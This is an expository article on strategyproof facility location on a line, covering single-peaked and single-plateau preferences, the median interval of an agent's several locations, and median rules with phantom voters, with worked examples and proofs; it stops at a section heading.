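# Single-peaked and single-plateau preferences in facility location, and the role of the median interval

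## One facility on a line and what each agent wants

In a facility location problem, a planner has to put one shared facility somewhere on a line, such as a library on a street, but only the people who will use it know where they want it. The line can also represent other options that run from low to high, such as the temperature of a classroom (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021, *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*) or a national income tax rate (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2009, *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*). The planner asks everyone for a location, and anyone may lie to pull the library closer. Researchers in social choice and mechanism design (the study of rules for people who have private information and interests of their own) want to know which rules leave nobody a reason to lie. The answer depends on whether people have a single best point or are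 equally happy anywhere along a stretch of the street, because a rule that works well in the first case can fail in the second.

### Three people, one library, no money

Three agents live on a long street, Ann at position 2, Ben at 3 and Cleo at 9. Each sends the planner a report, a number that may differ from the agent's true position. An agent's loss measures how bad the library's position is for that agent, and here it is the agent's distance to the library. If the library is at 4, Ann's loss is 2, Ben's is 1 and Cleo's is 5.

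A mechanism, or rule, is a function from the reports to a position, and the planner commits to it before anyone reports. On this street, the rule "build at the leftmost report" gives 2, and "build halfway between the two outermost reports" gives 5.5. The halfway rule looks fair because it makes the largest loss as small as possible. Ann and Cleo are both 3.5 away, and any other position is worse for one of them. But if Cleo reports 16 instead of 9, the halfway point moves to 9, which puts the library at her door.

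If the planner could charge people, payments could remove the incentive to misreport. In a scheme Procaccia and Tennenholtz describe, each agent pays the distance between where the library goes with her report and where it would go without it. Without Cleo, the halfway point is 2.5. If she is honest, the library goes to 5.5, so she pays 3 and walks 3.5, for a total of 6.5. If she reports 16, she pays 6.5 and walks nothing. No report can bring the total below 6.5, the distance from 2.5 to her house, so she gains nothing by lying. Most of the literature on facility location does without such payments. Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that money is often inappropriate for ethical reasons, as in political decisions, or for legal ones, as with donated organs.

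A rule is strategyproof if no agent can ever lower her loss by misreporting, whatever the others report. The halfway rule is not strategyproof, but the leftmost rule is. Under the leftmost rule, the library is already at Ann's location, and Ben and Cleo can only move it by reporting something below 2, which takes it further from both of them. Strategyproofness is a strict condition because it must hold for all possible reports, but this also means that an agent who knows the rule is strategyproof can tell the truth without guessing what her neighbours will do.

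That assurance comes with a larger loss for Cleo, who loses 7 under the leftmost rule and 3.5 under the halfway rule. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a largest loss below twice the smallest possible. Suppose some rule did. With agents at 0 and 1, the smallest possible largest loss is 0.5, so the rule must keep the largest loss under 1 and return a point strictly between them, say 0.6. (The argument is the same for any other point between them.) Now suppose the second agent lives at 0.6 instead of 1. The smallest possible largest loss is 0.3, so the rule must keep the largest loss under 0.6, which means the facility lies strictly between 0 and 0.6. If the second agent reports 1 instead, the rule returns 0.6, her true location, so she gains by lying.

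A rule is anonymous if the outcome does not depend on which agent sent which report. If Ann and Cleo swap reports, the leftmost rule still gives 2. The rule "build wherever Ann says" is also strategyproof, but it is not anonymous. When each agent has several locations, an anonymous rule can still take into account which locations came from the same agent, but not that agent's name.

### One best point, a best stretch, and other shapes

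Agents can have losses other than the distance to a single house. In an example from Procaccia and Tennenholtz, a real estate agent looks after several properties, and her loss is the sum of the distances from the library to each. The theory therefore needs a way to describe what agents want that does not depend on one formula.

Berga and Moreno (2008), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, give the definitions in a convenient form. Write $u(x)$ for how well an agent likes point $x$; a higher $u$ means a lower loss. Her preference is single-plateaued if there are two points $p^- \le p^+$ such that

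- the points from $p^-$ to $p^+$ are exactly her best points, all equally good, and
- whenever $y < z \le p^-$ or $p^+ \le z < y$, she strictly prefers $z$ to $y$, that is, $u(z) > u(y)$.

The second condition means that, on each side of the best interval, she is strictly worse off the further away the facility is. The interval from $p^-$ to $p^+$ is her plateau. Her preference is single-peaked if $p^- = p^+$, so that the plateau is a single point, her peak. Every single-peaked preference is therefore single-plateaued, with a plateau of length zero.

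The table gives the losses of three agents for nine positions of the facility. The first agent has one house, at 3, and her loss is its distance from the facility. The second has houses at 2 and 6, and her loss is the sum of their distances from the facility. The third lives at 4 and wants the facility exactly two steps away, close enough to walk to but too far away to hear. Her loss is the difference between its actual distance and two steps.

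| Position | One house at 3 | Houses at 2 and 6 | Lives at 4, wants it 2 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The first column is single-peaked, with its peak at 3. The second is single-plateaued, with $p^- = 2$ and $p^+ = 6$. The third is neither, because its best points are 2 and 6 and the points between them are worse, so the best points don't form an interval. In *Facility location with double-peaked preference* (2015), every agent has preferences of this third kind, with two peaks at equal distances on either side of her location.

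Two other preference shapes fall outside the definitions. In the first, someone whose house is at 3 walks up to four blocks and takes a bus for anything further, so positions 8 and 9 are equally bad for her. She has one best point, but her loss is flat far away from it, and the definitions allow a flat stretch only at the top of the preference. In the second, someone wants a waste plant as far away as possible, so she has a worst point where the others have a best one. This preference is called single-dipped, and *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) covers it alongside the single-peaked kind.

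### What the definitions do not fix

It is easy to read more into "single-peaked" than is there, mostly because the standard example, distance to one house, is so regular.

The definitions do not require symmetry. For example, an agent with houses at 2, 3 and 9 has a single-peaked preference with her peak at 3, where her loss is 7. Her loss is 11 at 1, two steps to the left, but only 9 at 5, two steps to the right, because 5 is closer to the house at 9.

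Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, notes that two agents with the same peak agree about any two points on the same side of it but may disagree about points on opposite sides. Between positions 1 and 6, an agent with one house at 3 prefers 1, where its loss is 2 rather than 3. An agent with houses at 2, 3 and 9 prefers 6, where its loss is 10 rather than 11. A planner who knows only that both peaks are at 3 cannot tell which agent would vote for 1. A point on one side of the peak may also have no equally good point on the other. If the street begins at 0, no point to the left of 3 is as bad as position 8 for the agent with one house.

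Symmetry would be a substantial extra assumption. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, found that when every agent's preference is symmetric around her peak, other rules are strategyproof besides the median-type rules that Moulin found for single-peaked preferences in general. A strategyproof rule must guard against lies from every possible kind of agent, so allowing fewer kinds leaves fewer lies to guard against.

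The loss curve does not have to be convex either, so each further step from the peak can add less loss than the one before. Suppose an agent's loss is the square root of her distance from 3. Her loss is 1 at position 4 and 2 at position 7, so the first step adds as much loss as the next three together. Her preference is still single-peaked. Berga and Moreno assume "convex preferences" throughout, but they use the term in the economist's sense, in which the points an agent likes at least as much as a given point form an unbroken interval. The square-root agent's preference is convex in this sense.

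Single-peaked and single-plateau preferences only rank positions. If an agent's losses double, her ranking stays the same, and so do her incentives to lie. The sizes of losses matter only when we add them across agents, for instance to find the position with the smallest total distance.

### Lying together, and wasting a chance to please someone

A rule is group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that every member strictly gains. The leftmost rule has this property because any coalition that moves the library to the right must include Ann, who has nothing to gain. Strong group strategyproofness also rules out misreports that benefit some members and harm none. When agents have plateaus, a rule can easily satisfy the first version but not the strong one.

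Suppose Dana owns the houses at 2 and 6, and the rule is to build the library at the left end of Dana's best stretch, so it goes to 2. Cleo, at 9, asks Dana for a favour, and Dana reports both her houses at 6. The library moves to 6, Cleo's loss falls from 7 to 3, and Dana's stays at 4. The rule is group strategyproof, because no coalition can make Dana strictly better off and no coalition without her can move the library. It is not strongly group strategyproof, because Dana can help Cleo without losing anything herself. Procaccia and Tennenholtz defend the weaker notion by arguing that, without side payments, an agent who does not strictly gain has no incentive to join a coalition. That is reasonable, though Dana has no reason to refuse either, and neighbours do favours for each other without being paid.

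Efficiency also has a stronger and a weaker form. A position is Pareto efficient if no other is better for some agent and worse for none. It is weakly efficient if no other is better for every agent. With Ann, Ben and Cleo on the street, position 20 is neither, since all three would rather have the library at 9. With only Dana and Cleo, position 2 is weakly efficient because no position is better for Dana, but it is not Pareto efficient because 6 is better for Cleo and just as good for Dana.

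If every agent has a single peak, the two notions of efficiency coincide, as Weymark notes. Suppose position $y$ is better than $x$ for someone and worse for no one, and take any $z$ strictly between them. An agent whose peak lies on $x$'s side of $z$ prefers $z$ to $y$, which she likes at least as much as $x$. Moving the facility from $x$ to $z$ brings it closer to any other agent's peak, so she also prefers $z$ to $x$. Everyone therefore strictly prefers $z$ to $x$, so $x$ is not weakly efficient. The argument fails for Dana because every $z$ between 2 and 6 is as good to her as $x$.

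### Why the shape of preferences matters, and where the ideas come from

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if agents may have any preferences, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance and can return at least three different outcomes must be a dictatorship, which always gives one particular agent what she likes best. Single-peaked and single-plateau preferences rule out many of the rankings behind that result, so strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike become possible.

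In 1948 the economist Duncan Black used single-peaked preferences to study committees that choose among motions, such as proposals for the legal school-leaving age. Each member has a favourite figure and likes others less the further they are from it. Black showed that the median of the members' peaks beats every other motion in a simple majority vote. With an even number of members, the two middle peaks can tie, and then the chair decides. Black assumed that members vote sincerely, but as Vlek (2009) recounts in *Duncan Black*, his result also implies that no member or group could get something they like better by voting otherwise.

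Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, made truthfulness the main question. He called the assumptions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem too demanding and relaxed them by considering single-peaked preferences. He found a family of truthful rules that take the median of the agents' peaks and a few fixed ballots. In *Generalized Condorcet-winners for single peaked and single-plateau preferences* (1984), Moulin extended related results to agents with plateaus, and Dolors Berga characterised the strategyproof voting rules for such agents in 1998. Doghmi and Ziad (2013), in *Nash Implementation in Private Good Economies with Single-Plateaued Preferences*, explain the interest in plateaus by noting that requiring everyone to have exactly one best option is a strong and not always natural assumption. Berga (2025), in *A note on strategy-proofness and single-plateaued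 preferences*, gives a procedure for building strategyproof rules for agents with plateaus one agent at a time.

The computer scientists Procaccia and Tennenholtz introduced agents with several locations to facility location in 2009, after work by Ofer Dekel and colleagues on machine learning from data whose owners may lie. They studied how much extra total distance a planner must accept to keep agents truthful. Yan and Chen (2020), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces*, connected this work to the older research on plateaus. They showed that an agent who wants to minimize the sum of her distances to several locations has a single-plateau preference, and that her plateau is the median interval of those locations.

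## Why a sum of distances is flat between the two middle locations

The median interval result follows from counting how many locations the facility moves toward and how many it moves away from. Erin owns four shops on the street, at 0, 4, 10 and 12, and her loss is the sum of their distances from the library. If the planner moves the library from 7 to 8, it gets 1 further from the shops at 0 and 4 and 1 closer to the shops at 10 and 12, so her total stays at 18. Moving it from 3 to 4 brings it closer to three shops and further from one, so her total falls from 20 to 18.

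### The slope is a count

Let an agent have $m$ locations $y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_m$, and let her loss from a facility at $x$ be

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} |x - y_j|.$$

At a position $x$ that is not one of her locations, the slope of her loss is $L - R$, where $L$ is the number of her locations to the left of $x$ and $R$ is the number to the right. If the facility moves right from $x$ by a small distance $h$, without reaching another location, $L$ of her distances grow by $h$ and $R$ shrink by $h$, so her loss changes by $(L - R)h$. Erin's slopes are as follows.

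| Stretch of the street | Shops to the left | Shops to the right | Slope | Erin's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | falls to 26 |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | falls from 26 to 18 |
| 4 to 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | stays at 18 |
| 10 to 12 | 3 | 1 | +2 | rises from 18 to 22 |
| Right of 12 | 4 | 0 | +4 | rises from 22 |

The loss at any position follows from the table. At 3 it is 26 − 3 × 2 = 20, and at 11 it is 18 + 2 = 20.

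In *A Simple Noncalculus Proof That the Median Minimizes the Sum* (1990), Schwertman, Gilks and Cameron wrote the loss on each stretch as a formula. With $L$ locations on the left and $R = m - L$ on the right, the slope is $2L - m$, and the loss is $(2L - m)x$, minus the sum of the locations on the left, plus the sum of the locations on the right. Between 0 and 4, Erin's loss is $-2x - 0 + (4 + 10 + 12) = 26 - 2x$. Between 4 and 10, the $x$ term disappears and her loss is $-(0 + 4) + (10 + 12) = 18$.

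The loss has a kink at each location, so it has no single slope there. Schwertman and his co-authors warn that a proof by differentiation needs considerable care because of these kinks and because $L$ changes with $x$. We can instead use the slopes just to the left and just to the right of a point. In *Wasserstein medians*, Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023) use these one-sided slopes to find the best points. A point is best exactly when the slope just to its left is zero or negative and the slope just to its right is zero or positive. At Erin's shop at 4 the two slopes are −2 and 0, so 4 is a best point. At her shop at 0 they are −4 and −2, so she would still gain if the library moved right.

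### The proof

The median interval of the agent's locations runs from $y^0$ to $y^1$. If she has an even number of locations, $m = 2k$, then $y^0 = y_k$ and $y^1 = y_{k+1}$. If she has an odd number, $m = 2k + 1$, both ends are the middle location $y_{k+1}$. The proposition that Yan and Chen state has three parts:

1. Every point from $y^0$ to $y^1$ gives the agent her smallest possible loss.
2. To the left of $y^0$, her loss is strictly larger the further left the facility is, and always larger than at $y^0$.
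3. To the right of $y^1$, her loss is strictly larger the further right the facility is, and always larger than at $y^1$.

We prove the second part first. Take any $x$ to the left of $y^0$. The locations at or to the left of $x$ all come before $y^0$ in the order, so there are at most $k - 1$ of them if $m = 2k$, and at most $k$ if $m = 2k + 1$. The slope just to the right of $x$ is therefore at most $(k-1) - (k+1) = -2$ when $m$ is even, and at most $k - (k+1) = -1$ when $m$ is odd. The loss is also continuous, because each distance in the sum is continuous, so it falls strictly up to $y^0$. The third part follows in the same way, with left and right exchanged.

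For the first part, suppose $y^0$ and $y^1$ are different points. Then $m$ is even, and every point strictly between them has exactly $k$ locations on each side. The slope there is zero, so the loss is the same at every point from $y^0$ to $y^1$. By the other two parts, every point outside the interval has a larger loss, so this constant loss is the smallest possible. If $y^0 = y^1$, the interval is one point, and by the same two parts every other point has a larger loss.

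Together the three parts match the definition of a single-plateaued preference, with $p^- = y^0$ and $p^+ = y^1$.

### Pairing the locations from the outside in

Schwertman and his co-authors prove, without using slopes, that the middle is best. They pair the outermost locations, then the next two, and so on inwards. Erin's pairs are 0 with 12 and 4 with 10. The distances to 0 and 12 add up to 12 for any point between them, and to 12 plus twice the distance to the nearer end for any point outside. The distances to 4 and 10 add up to 6 for any point between them and to more for any point outside. A point from 4 to 10 lies inside both pairs, so both sums are as small as they can be, and the total is 12 + 6 = 18. The point 2 lies inside the outer pair but outside the inner one, so its total is 12 + 10 = 22. If the number of locations is odd, the middle one has no partner, and its distance is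 zero only if the facility is at that exact spot.

The pairing also shows that the smallest loss is the sum of the gaps between paired locations. Hanley, Joseph and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Median as the Minimum-Deviation Location*, built a program in 2001 that lets students see this. The student tries different places to wait in front of a row of elevators, any of which may open next, and the program draws the distance to each elevator as a line. Anywhere between the two middle elevators, the lines add up to the sum of the gaps between paired elevators. If she leaves that stretch, she moves away from more elevators than she moves towards, so the total rises.

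Only the sum stays the same between the two middle locations; the individual distances change. With the library at 4, Erin's four distances are 4, 0, 6 and 8. With the library at 10, they are 10, 6, 0 and 2. If each shop had its own manager, the managers would disagree about these two positions, although the owner is indifferent. Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators*, study a political version, in which each district sends a representative who wants to minimize the total distance between the decision and the positions of the district's citizens. A representative with citizens at 0, 4, 10 and 12 is indifferent between 4 and 10, but each citizen prefers the closer one.

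### Odd numbers, shared addresses and unequal weights

Suppose Erin sells the shop at 12 and keeps those at 0, 4 and 10. The slopes are now −3, −1, +1 and +3. When $m$ is odd, $L$ and $R$ cannot be equal, so the slope is never zero and the loss has a single lowest point. Here that point is 4, where Erin's loss is 10, compared with 11 at both 3 and 5. If she then buys a new shop, 4 becomes one end of a plateau, and which end depends on where the new shop is. A shop at 12 gives her the interval from 4 to 10 again, and a shop at −5 gives her the interval from 0 to 4.

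An even number of locations doesn't guarantee a plateau, because the two middle locations may be the same point. Suppose an agent has locations 0, 4, 4 and 12, perhaps because she owns two flats at one address. The slope of her total distance jumps from −2 to +2 at 4, where the facility passes two locations at once. The slope is never zero, so 4 is her only best point. Repeated locations don't prevent a plateau if the two middle locations differ. An agent with locations 4, 4, 10 and 30 has a plateau from 4 to 10, just as Erin does.

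If Erin drives to one shop more often than to the others, she may want to give its distance more weight. Her loss is then $\sum_j w_j |x - y_j|$ with positive weights $w_j$. The earlier argument still works with weights in place of counts, so the slope is the total weight to the left of $x$ minus the total weight to the right.

When locations have weights, the best points are the weighted medians. The method in Asamov and Ben-Israel (2015), *A Probabilistic $\ell_1$ Method for Clustering High Dimensional Data*, adds up the weights from left to right and stops at the first location where the running total reaches at least half of the total weight. If the running total is then more than half, that location is the only best point. If it is exactly half, every point from there to the next location is equally good. They also explain that whole-number weights add nothing new, since a location of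 weight 3 is the same as three locations at one address.

So the plateau exists only if the running total of the weights is exactly half their sum at one of the shops. If Erin gives weight 3 to the shop at 0 and weight 1 to each of the others, this happens at 0, and her plateau runs from 0 to 4. If she gives weight 1 to the first three shops and 1.01 to the one at 12, no running total is exactly half. Her loss then falls slightly from 18.08 at 4 to 18.02 at 10, which is her single best point, so her preference is single-peaked, though the difference of 0.06 may be too small for her to notice.

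Carlier and colleagues point out that a plateau is impossible, wherever the locations are, when no group of the weights adds up to exactly half the total. With weights 1, 2 and 4, for example, half the total is 3.5, which no group adds up to. With weights 1, 2 and 3, half the total is 3, and whether there is a plateau depends on the order of the locations. If the location with weight 3 is at one end, the other two weights together equal it and the agent has a plateau. If it is in the middle, the slope jumps from negative to positive there and the agent has a single best point.

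Weighted medians are much older than mechanism design. *A practically efficient fixed-pivot selection algorithm and its extensible MATLAB suite* (2023) traces them to the problem of fitting a line to observations with the smallest possible sum of deviations, which Boscovich and Simpson formulated in 1760. In 1818 Laplace found that a weighted median gives the slope of the line.

### What the median interval leaves out

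Frank has locations 4, 4, 10 and 30, so his median interval runs from 4 to 10, like Erin's. Each of them likes all points in that interval equally and prefers them to any point outside it. But they can rank points outside it differently. Erin prefers position 2 to position 13, because her loss is 22 at 2 and 26 at 13. Frank prefers 13 to 2, because his loss is 38 at 13 and 40 at 2. Each step left from 4 adds 4 to Frank's loss, because all his locations are to the right, while the first four steps add only 2 each to Erin's. Each step right from 10 adds 2 to Frank's loss as far as 30, while Erin's loss rises by 2 per step only as far as 12 and by 4 per step after that.

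As with agents who share a peak, a planner who knows only the interval can't always tell how an agent ranks points on opposite sides of it. Knowing the number of locations settles some of these comparisons. If an agent has four locations and a plateau, each step away from the plateau adds at least 2 and at most 4 to her total distance, so she can't prefer a point that is more than twice as far from the plateau as one on the other side. Neither Erin nor Frank could prefer 0 to 11, since 0 is four steps outside the interval and 11 is only one.

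That limit is weaker when an agent has more locations. Someone with four locations at 0, one at 4 and five at 10 also has the median interval [4, 10], but she prefers 0 to 11, with a loss of 54 against 56. If the planner knows nothing about how many locations an agent has, the median interval puts no limit on how she compares points on opposite sides of it. Most of the rules in this literature use only the interval or a point in it, though Yan and Chen show that some strategyproof rules also use comparisons between points outside it.

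### Which losses are sums of distances

The slope of a sum of distances is $-m$ to the left of all $m$ locations. Each time the facility moves right past a location, that location switches from the right-hand count to the left-hand count, so the slope rises by 2, or by 2 for each copy if several locations coincide, until it reaches $+m$. The loss is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight pieces, and convex, because the slope never falls.

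The converse also holds, up to a constant. Suppose a loss curve is made of straight pieces whose slopes run from $-m$ to $+m$ and rise by an even whole number at each kink. Placing $k$ locations at each kink where the slope rises by $2k$ gives a sum of distances with the same slope as the loss curve everywhere. The two curves therefore differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect which positions the agent prefers.

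Many single-plateau preferences do not fit this pattern, even if we look only at the ranking of positions and ignore the sizes of the losses. Suppose Gail lives at 3 on a steep street, and reaching a facility to her left takes her twice as much effort per step as reaching one to her right. She is indifferent between 2 and 5, between 1 and 7, between 0 and 9, and so on. Her preference is single-peaked, but no set of locations could produce it. Beyond the outermost locations, a sum of distances rises by $m$ for each further step in either direction. If Gail had such a loss and were indifferent between two points, one beyond the outermost location on each side, then moving the left point one step further out and the right point two steps further out would add $m$ to her loss on the left and $2m$ on the right, so she would no longer be indifferent.

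Agents who minimize sums of distances are thus a special class of single-plateau agents. As with symmetric preferences, more rules may be strategyproof for the smaller class, so a proof that only certain rules are strategyproof for all single-plateau agents does not necessarily apply to agents with several locations.

### Squared distances and the largest distance

Someone with several locations does not necessarily care about the sum of distances. Hanley and colleagues report that many students, asked where to wait for one of three unequally spaced elevators, would stand at the average of the elevators' positions. These students believe that this minimizes the average distance, but it minimizes the average squared distance.

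Squaring makes one long distance count for more than several short ones. Write $\bar{y}$ for the mean of the agent's locations. Expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} (x - y_j)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (y_j - \bar{y})^2 + m\,(x - \bar{y})^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on where the facility is. The second is zero at the mean and strictly increases with distance from it, so the preference is single-peaked and symmetric about its peak at the mean. If Erin wanted to minimize the sum of squared distances, her only best point would be 6.5, and she would prefer 4 to 10.

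A third kind of agent cares only about her most distant location. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the sum of distances when the planner wants to make the total distance small, and the largest distance when the planner wants to make the largest distance small. Whatever the position $x$, the agent's most distant location is either her leftmost one, $y_1$, or her rightmost one, $y_m$, so her loss is the larger of $x - y_1$ and $y_m - x$. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. The sum is $y_m - y_1$, and the difference, ignoring its sign, is $|2x - (y_1 + y_m)|$. With $c = (y_1 + y_m)/2$ for the midpoint of the two outermost locations, this gives the identity that Procaccia and Tennenholtz call crucial:

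$$\max_j |x - y_j| = |x - c| + \frac{y_m - y_1}{2}.$$

The last term is again a constant, so an agent who cares only about her largest distance ranks positions as if she had one house at $c$. Her locations between the two outermost ones don't affect the ranking. Wang, Fang and Liu (2025), in *Facility Location Games for Multi-Location Agents with Satisfaction*, build on the same identity. They measure an agent's satisfaction on a scale from her worst possible position to her best, and find that under the largest-distance measure, her satisfaction depends only on the midpoint.

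The table compares the three losses for someone with Erin's four shops.

| Position | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 140 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 116 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 92 | 6 |
| 6.5 | 18 | 91 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 140 | 10 |
| 11 | 20 | 172 | 11 |

Moving an outer location farther away also shifts the mean and the midpoint, but not the median interval. If Erin's last shop were at 112 instead of 12, the mean would move from 6.5 to 31.5 and the midpoint from 6 to 56, but the median interval would still be [4, 10]. Statisticians value medians for this robustness. Carlier and colleagues prove a version of it for medians of whole probability distributions. They show that, with equal weights, one must alter at least half of the sample to move the median far off.

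Which loss is realistic depends on what the distances represent. Hanley and colleagues suggest that a sum fits the fuel costs of many repeated trips, while planners who place a fire station or an ambulance may care more about the largest distance. The choice of loss also determines the shape of the preference. Dana's houses are at 2 and 6, and the sum of distances is flat between them. The sum of squared distances is 16 at each house and 8 halfway, so the midpoint is the single best location. The sum of the square roots of the distances is 2 at each house and about 2.8 halfway, so the two houses are the best locations, the points between them are worse, and the preference is not single-plateaued. Absolute distance is the borderline case between squares and square roots because each extra step adds the same amount however far away the facility already is.

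Agents who want to minimize the sum of their squared distances, or their largest distance, have a single peak, so the planner can treat each one as having a single location. Procaccia and Tennenholtz do this for the largest distance, with a rule that replaces each agent's locations with their midpoint and builds at the leftmost midpoint. The rule is group strategyproof, and the largest distance it produces is at most twice the smallest possible.

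## Why the median is truthful when each agent has one best point

If every agent has a single peak, the planner can ask for the peaks and build the library at their median. If Ann, Ben and Cleo have peaks at 2, 3 and 9, the library goes at 3. Cleo would like it further right, but the median stays at 3 whether she reports 9, 16 or 1,000. She can move the library only by reporting a number below 3, and then it moves left, away from her peak.

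The mean does not have this property. The mean of 2, 3 and 9 is about 4.67, and it moves by a third of any change in a single report. If the others are honest, Cleo can get the library at exactly 9 by reporting 22, and Ann can get it at 2 by reporting −6. Requiring reports to lie on a street of finite length limits these lies but doesn't remove the reason for them. Suppose the street runs from 0 to 10, Ann and Ben report 0, and Cleo reports 10. The mean is now 3.33, which is still too far right for Ann and Ben and too far left for Cleo, and none of them can push it any further their way. The library ends up about 1.33 away from the mean of the true positions.

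### The proof for one agent and for a coalition

Let the number of agents $n$ be odd. Take an agent with peak $p$, let the others report anything, and let $m$ be the median when she reports $p$. If $p = m$, she has her best point. If $p < m$, any other report at or below $m$ leaves the median where it is, and a report above $m$ either leaves it there or moves it right. Every point to the right of $m$ is worse for her than $m$, so she cannot gain. The case $p > m$ is the mirror image. The proof does not require comparing points on opposite sides of her peak, so it also covers lopsided preferences, such as those of the agent with houses at 2, 3 and 9.

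Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call a rule that uses only the peaks strategyproof if an agent who misreports her peak can only leave the outcome where it is or move it further from her true peak on the same side. The outcome may not jump to the other side, even to a distant point, because an agent with that peak could prefer the new point.

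Coalitions cannot gain by misreporting either. Suppose a coalition moves the median from $m$ to a point further right. Under honest reports, at least $(n+1)/2$ peaks were at or to the left of $m$, and now fewer than that many reports are. So some member whose peak is at or to the left of $m$ has reported a number to the right of it, and the move takes the library further from her peak. The same argument applies to moves to the left. Every coalition that moves the median therefore makes at least one of its members strictly worse off, so the rule is also group strategyproof in the strong sense. Dana could help Cleo without hurting herself only because she was indifferent among all locations between her two houses.

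With an even number of agents there are two middle peaks, and the planner can commit to always using the left one. The same proof covers this rule and any other that uses a fixed place in the order, such as the second peak from the left. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists all these rules as strategyproof. Building halfway between the two middle peaks is not strategyproof, because with only two agents this is the halfway rule, under which an agent can gain by exaggerating.

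### Total distance and majority votes

If each agent's loss is her distance to the library, the total loss at $x$ is $|x-2| + |x-3| + |x-9|$. This is also the loss of a single agent with locations at 2, 3 and 9, so by the same slope count, the median minimizes the total. The total is 7 at the median and about 8.67 at the mean. If the number of agents is even, every point between the two middle peaks minimizes the total.

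So a planner who wants the smallest total distance loses nothing by keeping agents truthful, as Procaccia and Tennenholtz observe. She does lose something if she wants to minimize the largest distance from any agent's peak to the facility. Under the median rule, that distance can equal the whole distance between the outermost peaks, which is twice what the halfway rule gives. No deterministic strategyproof rule has a better worst-case guarantee. On Ann's street, the largest distance is 6 under the median rule and 3.5 under the halfway rule.

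The median also wins every majority vote. Everyone whose peak is at or to the left of the median prefers it to any point further right, and with an odd number of agents that is more than half of them. Likewise, a majority prefers the median to any point further left. In a vote between 3 and 5, for example, Ann and Ben outvote Cleo. This is Black's result, and it needs only single-peaked preferences, whereas the result about total distance needs each agent's loss to be the distance from their peak. If Cleo lost 10 for every step instead of 1, the total loss would be smallest at 9, but 3 would still win every vote.

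### Adding fixed ballots

A planner who wants a rule that leans towards a default position can add fixed numbers to the reports before taking the median. In 1983, Kim Border and James Jordan described these numbers as the peaks of "phantom" voters, a name still in use. The proof above lets the other reports be anything, so it also holds when some of them come from phantoms.

The table shows the results of adding two phantoms to the reports 2, 3 and 9 on a street from 0 to 10.

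| Phantoms | All five numbers in order | Library |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 2, 3, 9 | 2, the leftmost peak |
| 0 and 10 | 0, 2, 3, 9, 10 | 3, the median peak |
| 10 and 10 | 2, 3, 9, 10, 10 | 9, the rightmost peak |
| 4 and 10 | 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 2, 3, 5, 5, 9 | 5 |
| 3.33 and 6.67 | 2, 3, 3.33, 6.67, 9 | 3.33 |

The leftmost rule is thus a median rule, and *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) describes it as the median with $n-1$ phantoms at 0. More generally, $n-k$ phantoms at the left end and $k-1$ at the right end give the $k$-th peak from the left. Two phantoms at 5 make 5 the default. The library leaves 5 only if all three peaks are on the same side of it, and then it goes to the nearest peak.

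The last row contains the position the lying agents reached under the mean. Once everyone has exaggerated as far as they usefully can, agents to the left of the mean report 0 and agents to the right report 10. With three agents, the mean can then settle only at 0, 3.33, 6.67, 10 or somebody's true peak. The median with evenly spaced phantoms picks the point where the mean settles, using honest reports. Jennings and colleagues show that this is the only proportional strategyproof rule. For example, if two of three agents live at 0 and one lives at 10, it places the library a third of the way along the street.

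Moulin's 1980 theorem says that phantoms generate every anonymous strategyproof rule of this kind. Suppose agents have single-peaked preferences and the rule uses only their reported peaks $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Then:

1. The rule is anonymous and strategyproof if and only if there are $n+1$ phantoms $b_0 \ge b_1 \ge \dots \ge b_n$ such that it always returns $\operatorname{med}\{x_1, \dots, x_n, b_0, \dots, b_n\}$.
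2. It is also Pareto efficient if and only if $n-1$ phantoms are enough.

If the street has no ends, we can also place phantoms at plus or minus infinity, as long as they are not all at the same infinity. Weymark adds that Moulin's results still hold if we replace strategyproofness with group strategyproofness, so a planner who worries about coalitions can still use any of these rules.

The number of phantoms affects whether the outcome must be Pareto efficient. With $n-1$ phantoms, the median is the $n$-th smallest of $2n-1$ numbers. The median and the numbers before it make $n$ numbers, so at least one of them is an agent's peak. The same is true of the median and the numbers after it. Since there are peaks at or to the left of the library and at or to the right of it, any move would hurt somebody, and the outcome is Pareto efficient. With $n+1$ phantoms, the library always lies between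 the smallest and the largest phantom. If the phantoms are 4, 4, 6 and 6, Ann, Ben and Cleo get the library at 4. If all three lived at 9, they would get it at 6, although they would all prefer 9. Putting all four phantoms at 5 is still strategyproof, but the library is then at 5 whatever anyone reports. An efficient rule must put the library at 0 if everyone lives there, and at 10 if everyone lives there, so at least one phantom must be at each end. These two cancel out in the median, leaving $n-1$.

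### What one agent can reach

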